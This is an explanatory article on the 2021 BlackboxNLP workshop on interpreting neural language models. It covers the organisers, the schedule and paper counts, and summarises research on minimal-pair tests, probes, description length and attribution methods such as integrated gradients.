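# BlackboxNLP 2021: the fourth workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language

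## The workshop, its organisers and its invited talks

BlackboxNLP 2021 was a one-day workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It took place on 11 November 2021, online and in Punta Cana in the Dominican Republic, alongside EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), one of the field's largest annual conferences. It was the fourth in its series, after workshops at EMNLP 2018 in Brussels, at the 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Florence, and online with EMNLP 2020.

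A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose workings are hidden. During the 2010s neural networks displaced most older methods of translation, question answering and similar tasks because they made fewer errors. Engineers could often read the rules or word counts inside an older system, but a neural network consists of millions of numbers that training sets automatically, hardly any of which have an obvious meaning. In the introduction to ACL's *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2021), the organisers wrote that the gains in accuracy had typically come "at the cost of our understanding of the system", and asked how anyone could assess what a network had learned.

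### BERT and four kinds of evidence

BERT, which Google released in October 2018, drew most of this interest in 2021. It is a transformer. For each word in a text, it computes a weighted mixture of information from the other words, an operation called attention, and it repeats this through a stack of layers (twelve in the smaller of the two original versions). Google first trained it on a large body of English text by hiding some of the words and adjusting the network's numbers until it predicted the hidden words well. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labels. A user then fine-tunes the network by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative".

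At every layer, BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smaller version. This representation depends on context, so "bank" has a different one next to "river" than next to "loan".

A model might succeed at predicting hidden words by using something like grammar, or merely by using statistics about which words tend to occur together. Subject-verb agreement is a convenient way to tell which. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the plural subject "keys" requires "are", but the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb, so a model that had only learned to match a verb to the nearest noun would produce "is". Researchers have four main ways of finding out what a model does with such a sentence.

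A behavioural test uses only the model's outputs. The researcher hides the verb and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two candidates, for instance with the score S = log P(are) − log P(is). If S is positive, the model passes. The two versions of the sentence form a minimal pair because they differ in only one feature. Given a thousand such pairs, a model that guessed at random would pass about half. A high pass rate rules out some shortcuts, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun, but does not show how the network arrives at its answer.

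Researchers often study the inside of the network with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's representations. They run many sentences through BERT, save one layer's representation at the position of the hidden verb, and train the probe to predict from those 768 numbers alone whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, information about the subject can be recovered from that layer. But BERT may not use that information when it predicts the verb, and a powerful enough probe may have learned part of the task by itself.

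Attribution scores each input word by how much it contributed to a single prediction. One simple method hides each word in turn and records how far S falls. If the prediction depends on the right word, hiding "keys" should lower S a lot, while hiding "cabinet" should change S little or even raise it. Many other methods exist, and they do not always agree, so it is hard to know which scores to trust.

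An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's input, internal values, parts or training, made to see how the output changes. The simplest one here replaces "keys" with "key" and checks that S turns negative. A more informative one changes the internal values. The researcher runs the model on the singular sentence, saves the representation of "key" at, say, the sixth layer, and substitutes it for the representation of "keys" while the model processes the plural sentence. If S turns negative, the choice of verb depends on the representation at that layer and position. If S doesn't change, the information may already have moved to other positions. Interventions give more direct evidence of cause than probes do, but an artificial change can also put the network into a state that never arises in ordinary use.

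Subject-verb agreement had been a topic at the workshop since its first edition. Mario Giulianelli, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema, with two colleagues, won the best-paper award in 2018 for probing, and then improving, how an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word) tracked whether a subject was singular or plural. All three helped run or open the 2021 edition.

### Organisers and call for papers

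Seven researchers organised the 2021 workshop. Jasmijn Bastings worked at Google in Amsterdam, Dieuwke Hupkes at Facebook AI Research and Hassan Sajjad at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Yonatan Belinkov was at the Technion in Israel, Yuval Pinter at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Mario Giulianelli at the University of Amsterdam. Emmanuel Dupoux was at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and also held a post at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science.

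Belinkov and Hupkes had been organisers since 2019, and Pinter and Sajjad had joined them for the 2020 edition, recorded in ACL's *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2020). ACL's *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018) lists the founders as Tal Linzen, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi. All three had left the organising team by 2021, but each co-authored a paper in that year's volume. Among their successors, Dupoux worked on reverse-engineering how infants acquire language, Sajjad on the analysis of individual neurons, and Bastings on explainability, fairness and robustness, according to the workshop's site, BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and interpreting neural networks for NLP* (2021). Bastings, Belinkov and Hupkes stayed on the next year and three new organisers joined them, according to BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and interpreting neural networks for NLP* (2022).

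Pinter (2021) posted the final call for papers, *BlackboxNLP 2021 (at EMNLP)*, to a mailing list on 27 July. It set a deadline of 5 August and listed nine topics. Three of them closely match kinds of evidence described above: the network's response to carefully chosen inputs, the decoding of interpretable information from intermediate representations, and the explanation of specific predictions. The call also invited work that borrowed techniques from neuroscience, tested networks on simplified or formal languages, changed a network's design to make it easier to interpret, or built open-source tools. Another topic was adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. These are interventions of a sort, but the call did not list interventions on a model's internal values, and causal inference had a separate workshop at the same conference.

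The ninth topic was the evaluation of the analyses themselves ("how do we know that the analysis is valid?"). Four of the six archival papers the organisers chose for oral presentation seem, from their titles, to be as much about methods of analysis as about the models. They deal with harder test splits for probes, the limits of minimal pairs, the gap between automatic scores and human ratings of explanations, and how well people's explanations of a model's behaviour match what the model does.

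### A day in two halves

EMNLP's *Conference Handbook* (2021) describes that year's meeting as the first hybrid conference in EMNLP's history, and BlackboxNLP was one of its 23 workshops and partner events. The workshop had a virtual part from 2:00 to 8:45 and a second part, on site and online at once, from 9:00 to 18:15. It broadcast its plenary sessions over Zoom, where the audience could ask questions in the chat, and held its poster sessions in Gather.town, an online space where participants move around a map and talk to whoever is nearby.

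The printed programme gives these hours without a time zone. BlackboxNLP published its 2020 schedule in Punta Cana time, but the 2021 schedule may have used another. The early start was probably meant to help people in different parts of the world attend. The 2020 edition had held every activity twice for that reason, and the 2021 programme kept much of that arrangement. All three invited speakers appear in both the virtual and hybrid halves. Each half also has 90 minutes of oral sessions (two of 45 minutes in the virtual half and three of 30 in the hybrid half), enough for all six papers to be presented in both at 15 minutes each.

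The split also explains why the papers have "Online" in their page footers while the ACL catalogue entry gives the address as Punta Cana.

### How many papers

The organisers accepted 41 archival papers through the workshop's own review, in which reviewers did not know the authors' names. Archival papers report finished, unpublished research in up to eight pages plus references. Two more archival papers came through ACL Rolling Review, a new system that BlackboxNLP used for the first time in 2021. In this system, a central pool of reviewers assesses a paper, and the authors then submit it with its reviews to a conference or workshop of their choice. The printed volume contains all 43 papers, six presented as talks and 37 as posters.

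The workshop also included work that is not in its proceedings. Eight two-page extended abstracts described work in progress or research already published outside NLP. Eleven posters presented "Findings" papers, four from ACL and seven from EMNLP. EMNLP uses that label for papers that narrowly miss acceptance to the main conference but that reviewers consider solid enough to publish.

The table compares 2021 with the earlier editions, with archival papers counted from the contents pages. The count for 2019 is 28, but the organisers gave 29 in the introduction to ACL's *The BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019).

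| Edition | Host and place | Archival papers | Extended abstracts | Archival titles with "BERT" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP, Brussels | 33 | 23 | 0 |
| 2019 | ACL, Florence | 28 | 16 | 2 |
| 2020 | EMNLP, online | 32 | 9 | 8 |
| 2021 | EMNLP, Punta Cana and online | 43 | 8 | 8 |

The last column is a crude measure, since a paper can study BERT without naming it in the title, but it shows how quickly the workshop's subject matter changed. The first edition met only weeks after BERT's release, and many of its papers were about LSTMs.

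The 2021 edition had more archival papers than any other through 2025. The *BlackboxNLP* page of the ACL Anthology, the field's open archive, lists 44 items for 2021, apparently including the front matter, compared with 38 for 2022, 30 for 2023, 36 for 2024 and 33 for 2025. The 2021 volume lists about a hundred reviewers, roughly twice as many as in 2020.

### The invited speakers

Zuidema, listed in the programme as Jelle Zuidema, opened both halves of the day. Zuidema was then associate professor of computational linguistics and cognitive science at the University of Amsterdam, where the lab's interests included interpretability, bias, and the relevance of language models to the study of cognition and the brain. The lab had been working on probes, which it called "diagnostic classification", since 2016. The printed programme gives no titles for the invited talks, but the conference's video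 platform, Underline (2021), lists Zuidema's as *Language, Brains & Interpretability*, dated 10 November.

Earlier workshops had also covered the subject. Leila Wehbe spoke on language representations in brains and networks in 2018, and Idan Blank on the "blackbox" of the brain in 2020. Zuidema also co-wrote a 2019 workshop paper that compared language models with brains using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. In outline, researchers present the same sentences or words to a model and to people in a scanner. For each pair of items, they calculate the distance between the model's representations and the distance between the brain responses, then correlate the two sets of distances. The method can compare such different systems because it does not require matching single neurons to single numbers in the network.

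Ana Marasović was a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington who focused on models that give readable explanations of their decisions in tasks that require advanced reasoning. Marasović also co-authored one of the non-archival posters, on explaining a prediction by finding the smallest text edit that changes it.

Sara Hooker, a research scientist at Google Brain, came from outside the workshop's core field of language research. Her stated interests were interpretability, fairness and model compression (shrinking a trained network by removing some of its numbers or storing them less precisely). She worked on training models to meet several goals besides test-set accuracy, and on tools for auditing a model's behaviour. She was also a founding organiser of the Trustworthy ML Initiative, a forum and seminar series that several institutions ran together.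 Hooker and Marasović each had a 30-minute slot in the virtual part of the workshop and a 45-minute slot, including questions, in the hybrid part.

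## What BERT and other models knew: behavioural tests and probes

In 2021, minimal pairs were the usual behavioural test of a model's grammar. BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), a widely used English collection, contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs generated from templates. Two papers at the workshop argued that pass rates on such pairs can be misleading.

### Pairs that predict errors nobody sees

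In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) worked on machine translation, where it is easy to compare a system's test results with the translations it produces. The paper won the workshop's best-paper award, according to a notice from their institution, the University of Zurich (*BlackboxNLP 2021 best paper award goes to Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich*).

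A translation system gives each word of a proposed translation a probability, based on the source sentence and on the words before it. The score of the whole translation is the average of the logarithms:

score(Y|X) = (1/|Y|) × Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here X is the source sentence, Y is the proposed translation, and |Y| is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). Scores are negative, and a score nearer zero means a more probable translation.

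The test gives the system only two sentences, but a system in use searches for the most probable translation it can find, which may be neither. It can therefore pass the test and still produce a third sentence with a different mistake. It can also fail on two sentences so improbable that it would never produce either.

To see how often this happens, Vamvas and Sennrich tested two hypotheses they had good reason to think false. The hypotheses were that English–German systems use the vague noun *Ding* ("thing") everywhere, and that these systems use the genitive after prepositions that require the dative, a mistake German speakers make when they try too hard to be correct. Both errors are very rare in real machine translations, so a test that finds them gives a false positive.

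One of their examples starts from the sentence "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." The system's translation uses *Ausschuss* for "committee" and *Ernennung* for "appointment", and scores −0.09. A human translator used *Gremium* and *Personalie*, which are fluent but less expected, and that version scores only −3.61. Replacing *Personalie* with *Ding* raises the score to −2.34. The system therefore fails the pair, although its own translation doesn't contain *Ding* and scores far better than either sentence.

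Their remedy is to build pairs from machine-written text. They had four commercial systems translate the source sentences, then introduced the same errors into the translations. In the example, the commercial translation matches the system's own translation and scores −0.09, while the version with *Ding* scores −1.25, so the system passes.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind of system passed. It includes two errors that translation systems make in practice. The small system is "distilled", meaning it learned from a large system's translations instead of human ones.

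| Error | Large system, human text | Large system, machine text | Small system, human text | Small system, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague *Ding* (implausible) | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive (implausible) | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Dropped negative prefix *un-* | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Omitted clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

Machine-written pairs removed most of the false positives and still exposed omitted clauses. They probably also made the test easier, because machine translations often avoid difficult constructions. This is partly why the set of genitive pairs shrank from 3,404 to 635. Vamvas and Sennrich accepted that bias because they wanted to predict ordinary output. They recommended human-written pairs for testing how well a system handles unusual text.

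Another way to avoid the problem is to have the model generate text. In another paper in the ACL volume, Laura Aina and Tal Linzen gave GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 text generator) and an LSTM the beginnings of sentences with two possible structures. For example, in "After the dog scratched the vet", the vet may be the one scratched or the subject of the next clause. They sampled many continuations and counted how often each structure appeared. The models often produced both structures, and usually settled on the right one after a cue. The method can reveal continuations that researchers didn't think to include in a pair.

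### The Acceptability Delta Criterion

Vázquez Martínez (2021), in *The Acceptability Delta Criterion*, objected that the usual measure ignores how strong a preference is. People find some errors glaring and barely notice others, and a model with human-like knowledge of language should show the same differences.

The test material was LI-Adger, a collection of 519 sentence types and 4,177 sentences. It combines examples from a syntax textbook by David Adger with a random sample from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and it yields 2,365 minimal pairs. Earlier experiments had collected numerical ratings of these sentences from at least 40 people per sentence type. Vázquez Martínez put the human ratings and the model scores on comparable scales by subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation. For each pair, Δh is the human rating of the acceptable sentence minus that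 of the unacceptable one, and Δm is the same difference for the model. The model meets the criterion if

sign(Δh) = sign(Δm) and |Δh − Δm| < δ

with δ set to 0.5 in the strict version. People rated "John tried to win" at 1.45 and "John tried himself to win" at −0.87, so Δh is 2.32. For a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences, Δm was 0.63. The trigram model passes the usual test because 0.63 is positive, but it misses the human difference by 1.69 and fails the new one.

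BERT scored much lower on the new measure than on the usual one. The version that did best on the usual measure, which had been fine-tuned on linguists' judgements of grammaticality, dropped from 94% to 31%. The version that did best on the new measure had no such fine-tuning and dropped from 87% to 38%. (The paper's abstract pairs the 94% with the 38%, but the two figures belong to different versions of BERT.) The trigram model dropped from 75% to 30%.

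The trigram model's score of 75% means either that counts of three-word sequences capture three quarters of the phenomena in a syntax textbook and a leading journal, or that the usual test is too easy. Vázquez Martínez favoured the second explanation.

The low scores under the new criterion are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning had made BERT's output almost all-or-nothing, with most sentences scoring near 0.73 or near −1.40 on the standardised scale. The difference within a pair was therefore usually close to 0 or 2.1, and seldom matched a human difference in between. The scores also depend heavily on the threshold δ, and the best model reaches 66% when δ is 1. Where people see almost no difference between two sentences, whether a model meets the sign condition depends on noise. For example, people rated "Sarah counted the change accurately" only 0.02 above "Sarah accurately counted the change",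 which the experts had marked as unacceptable.

### Minimal pairs in 2025 and 2026

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, supplied a theory of when minimal pairs are a fair test. They treat the probability of a sentence s as the product of two things, what the speaker wants to express (the message m) and whether the speaker does so grammatically (g, which is 1 or 0):

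P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences isolates grammar when both express the same message, because the probability of the message, P(m), cancels out. If the messages differ, an ungrammatical sentence can get the higher probability because its message is likelier. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people seldom write about several moons.

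The theory predicts that no probability threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because messages vary so much in probability. It therefore answers critics who say that a model that grasps grammar should give every grammatical sentence a higher probability than every ungrammatical one. Hu and colleagues found no such threshold in 280,000 English and Chinese pairs. They also found that differences within pairs correlate between models and people. This supports the idea behind the Acceptability Delta Criterion, although the criterion requires the differences to be nearly equal, which is much stricter than correlation.

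Hu and colleagues advised against asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical, because the answer also depends on whether the model can handle the question. That advice may be becoming outdated. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compared methods on sentences that test focus, the part of a sentence that carries the emphasis. Small models did poorly when asked. With the larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family, showing both sentences and asking for a choice worked much better than comparing probabilities. The probability method was also hurt more when the sentences departed from a model's usual style, a weakness much like the one Vamvas and Sennrich had measured in translation systems.

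*FreqBLiMP* (2026) rebuilt BLiMP pairs with words of different frequencies and found that models' accuracy fell with rarer words on some types of pair. On those types, three native speakers could not decide on 16% of pairs with common words and 33% of pairs with the rarest ones. Some of the models' apparent loss of grammar may therefore come from the test sentences.

### Asking BERT for a category

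Behavioural tests can also examine knowledge of meaning. In *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, Hanna and Mareček (2021) tested whether BERT could name the category a word belongs to, such as "fruit" for "apple". They gave it sentences with a blank, such as "An apple is a ___", and looked at the word it ranked most probable. Their 863 words fell into 25 categories. Each category name was a single token in BERT's vocabulary, so BERT could in principle produce every answer.

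Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. BERT's top answer was right for 30% of words with the plain sentence, 16% with "An apple is a type of ___" and 48% with "a ___, such as an apple". The best prompt, which named two members of the category, as in "An apple is a ___. So is a pear.", reached 52%, or 57% when Hanna and Mareček ignored cases where BERT filled the blank with the word itself. They had picked the second word from the correct category, which reveals part of the answer. When they used an automatic measure of word similarity to pick it instead, the 57% fell to 47%.

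BERT probably did better than some of these figures suggest. The article "a" before the blank makes "animal" and "instrument" less likely answers because they need "an", and "felony" was scored as a wrong category for "embezzlement". Hanna and Mareček checked 100 of the errors from the "such as" prompt by hand and judged 35 of them correct. If that rate held for all the errors, the prompt's score would rise from 48% to about 66%.

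Other answers suggest that BERT was only continuing a familiar phrase. On a second list of 1,500 harder words, its top 15 answers to the "such as" prompt included "few" for 438 words, presumably because "a few, such as" is common in English. For 305 of the 1,500 words, its top answer to "My favorite ___ is" was "word".

Prompting needs no extra classifier, so a right answer must come from the model itself. That answer may still be a memorised phrase, and a wrong one may only mean that the prompt was badly worded. Hanna and Mareček concluded that BERT had some knowledge of categories but declined to say that it understood them. *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models* (Jain and Espinosa Anke, 2022) also found that the properties of the prompt determine how well this kind of method works.

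### Does the probe learn the task itself?

Probes avoid the problem of wording but have a serious flaw, which is that they can learn the task themselves. A probe on BERT can typically label parts of speech with more than 95% accuracy, but it is trained on examples that come with the right answers. It could learn that "the" is an article from any list of numbers that identifies the word, and classifiers have learned such tasks even from random word representations. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, had similarly warned that probes may get the answer from traces of the neighbouring words.

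In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) proposed training probes on easy examples and testing them on hard ones. A probe should then do well only if it draws on abstract grammatical information in BERT rather than memorised surface patterns. As a control, they trained a second probe on all the examples and gave it the same hard test.

They tried several definitions of "hard". Sentence length made little difference to part-of-speech labelling. A more revealing split put uses of a word with its most frequent label in the easy set and all other uses in the hard set, so that "run" as a verb might be easy and "run" as a noun hard. Memorising each word's usual label would then score zero on the hard set. Accuracy fell 23 to 42 points below the ordinary level, depending on the layer. It was especially low in BERT's early layers, which suggests that later layers hold more information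 that generalises beyond the individual word.

In the other revealing split, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained the probe to identify grammatical relations, such as subject or object, between adjacent words, then tested it on words at least five positions apart. It scored no higher than 46% at any layer, against up to 85% for the control. When they added pairs of words two positions apart to the training set, it reached 62%. They concluded that this setting gave no evidence that the probe was extracting useful linguistic knowledge.

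That may be slightly too harsh, because some relations seldom hold between adjacent words and the probe may have had few examples of them in training. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves warned that a failure does not prove that the information is absent, since the probe may have learned something else. They considered false positives the greater danger in probing at the time.

### Measuring the effort: description length

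Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, answered the objection by measuring how difficult it is to extract linguistic information with a probe. They used minimum description length, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov had introduced to probing in 2020.

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have a model's representations of N examples, but only the sender knows the labels. If there are K possible labels and the two ignore the representations, the sender needs N × log₂(K) bits to transmit them all. If the representations make the labels predictable, a much shorter message will do. In the version that Fayyaz and colleagues used, the sender transmits a small first batch, both sides train the same probe on it, and the probe's predictions shorten the next batch. They repeat this with ever larger batches. The total number of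 bits is the description length (MDL), and the result is reported as compression:

c = N × log₂(K) / MDL

A useless representation gives a compression, c, of 1. For grammatical relations, there were 203,919 examples and 49 labels, so encoding the labels without help from the representation would take about 1.14 million bits. BERT's eighth layer gave a compression of 15.25, reducing this to about 75,000 bits. A probe that learns the task slowly from many examples needs more bits to encode the early batches, even if its final accuracy is excellent.

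Fayyaz and colleagues compared BERT with two later models of the same size. XLNet learns to predict words in shuffled order, and ELECTRA learns to spot words that a second network has replaced. The table shows each model's highest compression, with the layer in brackets. Layer 0 is the input, before the model adds any context.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 15.25 (8) | 14.13 (6) | 16.15 (8) |
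| Types of name (person, event and so on) | 16.87 (9) | 15.46 (4) | 16.88 (6) |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 13.94 (7) | 13.32 (4) | 14.44 (7) |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 4.58 (9) | 3.97 (9) | 5.88 (10) |
| Relations such as entity and destination | 3.04 (9) | 2.97 (10) | 3.37 (8) |

Fayyaz and colleagues concluded that linguistic information sits earlier in XLNet than in BERT and deeper in ELECTRA. They based this on an average layer number weighted by compression, and the shifts are small. For phrases that refer to the same thing, the average is about 6.1 in XLNet, 6.5 in BERT and 6.8 in ELECTRA. For names, ELECTRA's average is slightly earlier than BERT's. The contrast is much clearer in the last layer, where compression for grammatical relations was 7.3 in XLNet, 11.1 in BERT and 13.6 in ELECTRA. They suspected that the training task was responsible,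 because BERT and XLNet must finish by predicting particular words, while ELECTRA has to judge whether a word fits its context.

Findings about BERT's layers did not carry over even to closely related models. Some earlier comparisons were also unreliable because they used a common method that lets the probe take a weighted mix of all the layers and treats each layer's weight as a sign of how much information it holds. In XLNet, the values at layer 0 are far smaller than in other layers, so a probe may give that layer a large weight just to compensate.

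Description length does not fully answer the objection. BERT's layer 0 reaches a compression of 5.99 for grammatical relations, so part of every score comes from the identity of the words involved. The test data may also contain shortcuts. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examines this problem for this family of tasks.

By 2024 description length was a standard check. *Holmes*, a benchmark of linguistic competence published that year, followed a review of more than 270 probing studies. It uses description length alongside control tasks, in which a probe has to learn meaningless labels. Harder test splits seem to be less common.

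### Cities on a map

Most probes test one label at a time. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, asked whether the representations of place names are arranged like the places themselves. They put the names of 3,527 cities into simple sentences such as "She moved to X", extracted the representations, and trained a linear probe on 80% of the cities to predict latitude and longitude. They tested it on the rest. For comparison they trained probes on shuffled coordinates and calculated

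error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task)

The larger version of BERT did best with the linear probe. Its average error was 3,077 km, against 6,911 km with shuffled coordinates, an error reduction of 0.555. GPT-2 did worst, at 4,498 km. The probes usually placed locations on the right continent, but their average errors were much larger than the distance between Paris and Rome, about 1,100 km. Predicting whether two countries share a border was far easier, with accuracies from 81% to 87% against about 50% by chance. Testing only such local facts would have greatly overstated the models' knowledge of geography.

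Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed representation, scored 3,447 km with the linear probe. With a small neural network as the probe, it scored 2,612 km and beat every newer model. It had also learned from far more text than BERT, so the difference between their scores may not be due to the type of model alone. Larger versions of BERT and of the similar model RoBERTa did better than smaller ones, which Liétard and colleagues took as a sign that geography can be learned from text alone.

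Even the modest success may overstate how map-like the representations are. Because the split was random, most test cities had neighbours from the same country in the training set. A probe could do fairly well by recognising the country and predicting a point near its centre, and the control with shuffled coordinates would not detect this. Holding out whole countries, in the spirit of Kunz and Kuhlmann, would be a stricter test. A poor result is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss a map that the model stores in a distorted form.

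In *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models* (2022), further training on text paired with locations made the distances between models' representations of ten Croatian and Serbian cities closely match the real distances. *Mapping the City Through the Lens of Language Models* (2026) compared figures for cities worldwide with what ten models treat as typical of a city by default. Official digital public-transport timetables cover 41% on the global measure but 100% in every model's default, and most of the defaults are also greener. These figures concern which cities dominate a model's picture of the world, and don't measure how accurately newer models place them on a map.

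## Explaining single predictions

Behavioural tests and probes describe a model over many sentences. Someone who wants to know why a model marked a particular review as negative needs an explanation of that single prediction. In 2021, such explanations usually consisted of attribution scores for the input words.

### Integrated gradients

Many attributions start from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input number changes very slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed how this can go wrong with a function of one variable:

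f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′ and averages the gradients along the straight line between them. The score of input number i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

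where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. That is the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the scores always add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness.

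For text, the baseline can be a list of zeros or the representation of a padding symbol. A word's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers that represent it. Software approximates the integral with an average over about 20 to 300 points.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms because they could find no experiment that distinguished a bad explanation from a good explanation of a badly behaved model. The axioms still leave some choices open. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Shapley values, which average over every order of switching the inputs on, give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes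 that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

### Comparing the scores with people's reasons

*To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) compared integrated gradients with what people expected to matter. It was one of the workshop's six talks in 2021. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the dataset, ANLI, annotators had written examples to fool a model. When they succeeded, they explained why the correct answer was correct and why they thought the model had gone wrong.

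Prasad and colleagues turned each written explanation into a score for every input word, in three ways:

- The "hard" measure gives a word 1 if it also appears in the explanation, and 0 otherwise. It ignores very common words.
- The "soft" measure trains a second model that reads the explanation along with the sentences, and takes that model's integrated gradients.
- The "expert" measure uses the judgement of three of the paper's authors, who marked the words that they believed the annotator had considered important.

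They then correlated these scores with the size of the original model's integrated gradients, ignoring whether a word pushed towards or away from the right answer. To remove chance patterns, they subtracted the correlation with an explanation written for a different example. The table shows the results for 60 examples that all eight models got wrong, with each model's accuracy on ANLI.

| Model | Hard | Soft | Expert | Accuracy (%) |
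|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 48.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 50.5 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 52.3 |
| BERT-large | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 55.4 |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 58.1 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | −0.003 | 0.29 | 40.0 |
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 35.8 |

BERT-base matched people best on every measure, and each base version did better than its larger counterpart. Small size alone did not ensure a close match, since the bag-of-words model hardly matched people at all.

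Accuracy did not predict the match. The expert measure did correlate with accuracy at 0.42, but only because the bag-of-words model was poor at both. Without it the correlation was −0.04. (Over the larger set of all wrong predictions, the hard measure did correlate with accuracy, at 0.39.)

Even the best match is modest, and the two automatic measures correlated only weakly with the experts (0.24 and 0.14). The study also covers only wrong predictions, because annotators explained nothing when the model was right. The effect of size may mean that larger models really depend on words people don't expect, or that integrated gradients describe larger networks less well.

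In *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, Stevens and Su (2020) obtained human reasons without extra annotation by using sentences from scientific papers that professional editors had corrected. BERT learned to predict whether a sentence needed editing. If an editor only fixed a spelling mistake, as in "The algorithm descripted in the previous sections", the misspelled word is the reason for the edit.

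Stevens and Su ranked the words of 1,321 such sentences by the attention they received in BERT's last layer, and again by the gradient multiplied by the input. A ranking scores 1 if it puts the editor's word first, ½ if second, and so on. Attention averaged 0.841, while the gradient method averaged 0.407, or 0.701 when they ignored the sign of the scores. Attention also scored higher on a harder set of sentences, from which editors had only deleted words.

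This result seems to favour attention, which many researchers had criticised as an explanation. But the paper's appendix reports that when BERT wrongly decided that a sentence with a spelling mistake needed no editing, attention still averaged 0.717 and ranked the misspelled word first 60% of the time. High attention to the right word therefore doesn't mean the decision followed from it.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

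Researchers distinguish between an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) and its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model did). Stevens and Su state that they measured plausibility.

Faithfulness and plausibility can conflict. Some inference models answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. A faithful explanation of such a model would highlight the repeated words, which few people would accept as a good reason. An explanation that highlighted more sensible words would be more plausible but false. *ExSum* (2022) points out that correct explanations of some models should match human expectations poorly. Plausibility still has some value, because when two explanations are equally correct, the more familiar one may be easier to understand.

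Automatic scores for plausibility also have problems. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied models that write a sentence explaining their answer. Researchers usually grade such sentences with BLEU, which counts the word sequences they share with a reference explanation written by a person. Schuff and colleagues had 290 crowdworkers rate seven models and the human-written references on 100 pairs of sentences. They collected 4,000 ratings on each of four questions: whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation was correct, whether it was grammatical and whether it included the necessary common sense.

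The best model had a BLEU score of 29.0 and the worst 18.8, but people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any question. Pairs of models differed significantly only on the correctness of explanations, and the model that did best there did not have the best automatic scores. The human-written references ranked in the lower half on all four questions, so similarity to them may be a poor target. The models may still differ in quality, since a study with this many comparisons can miss moderate differences.

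### Explanations that change when the prediction doesn't

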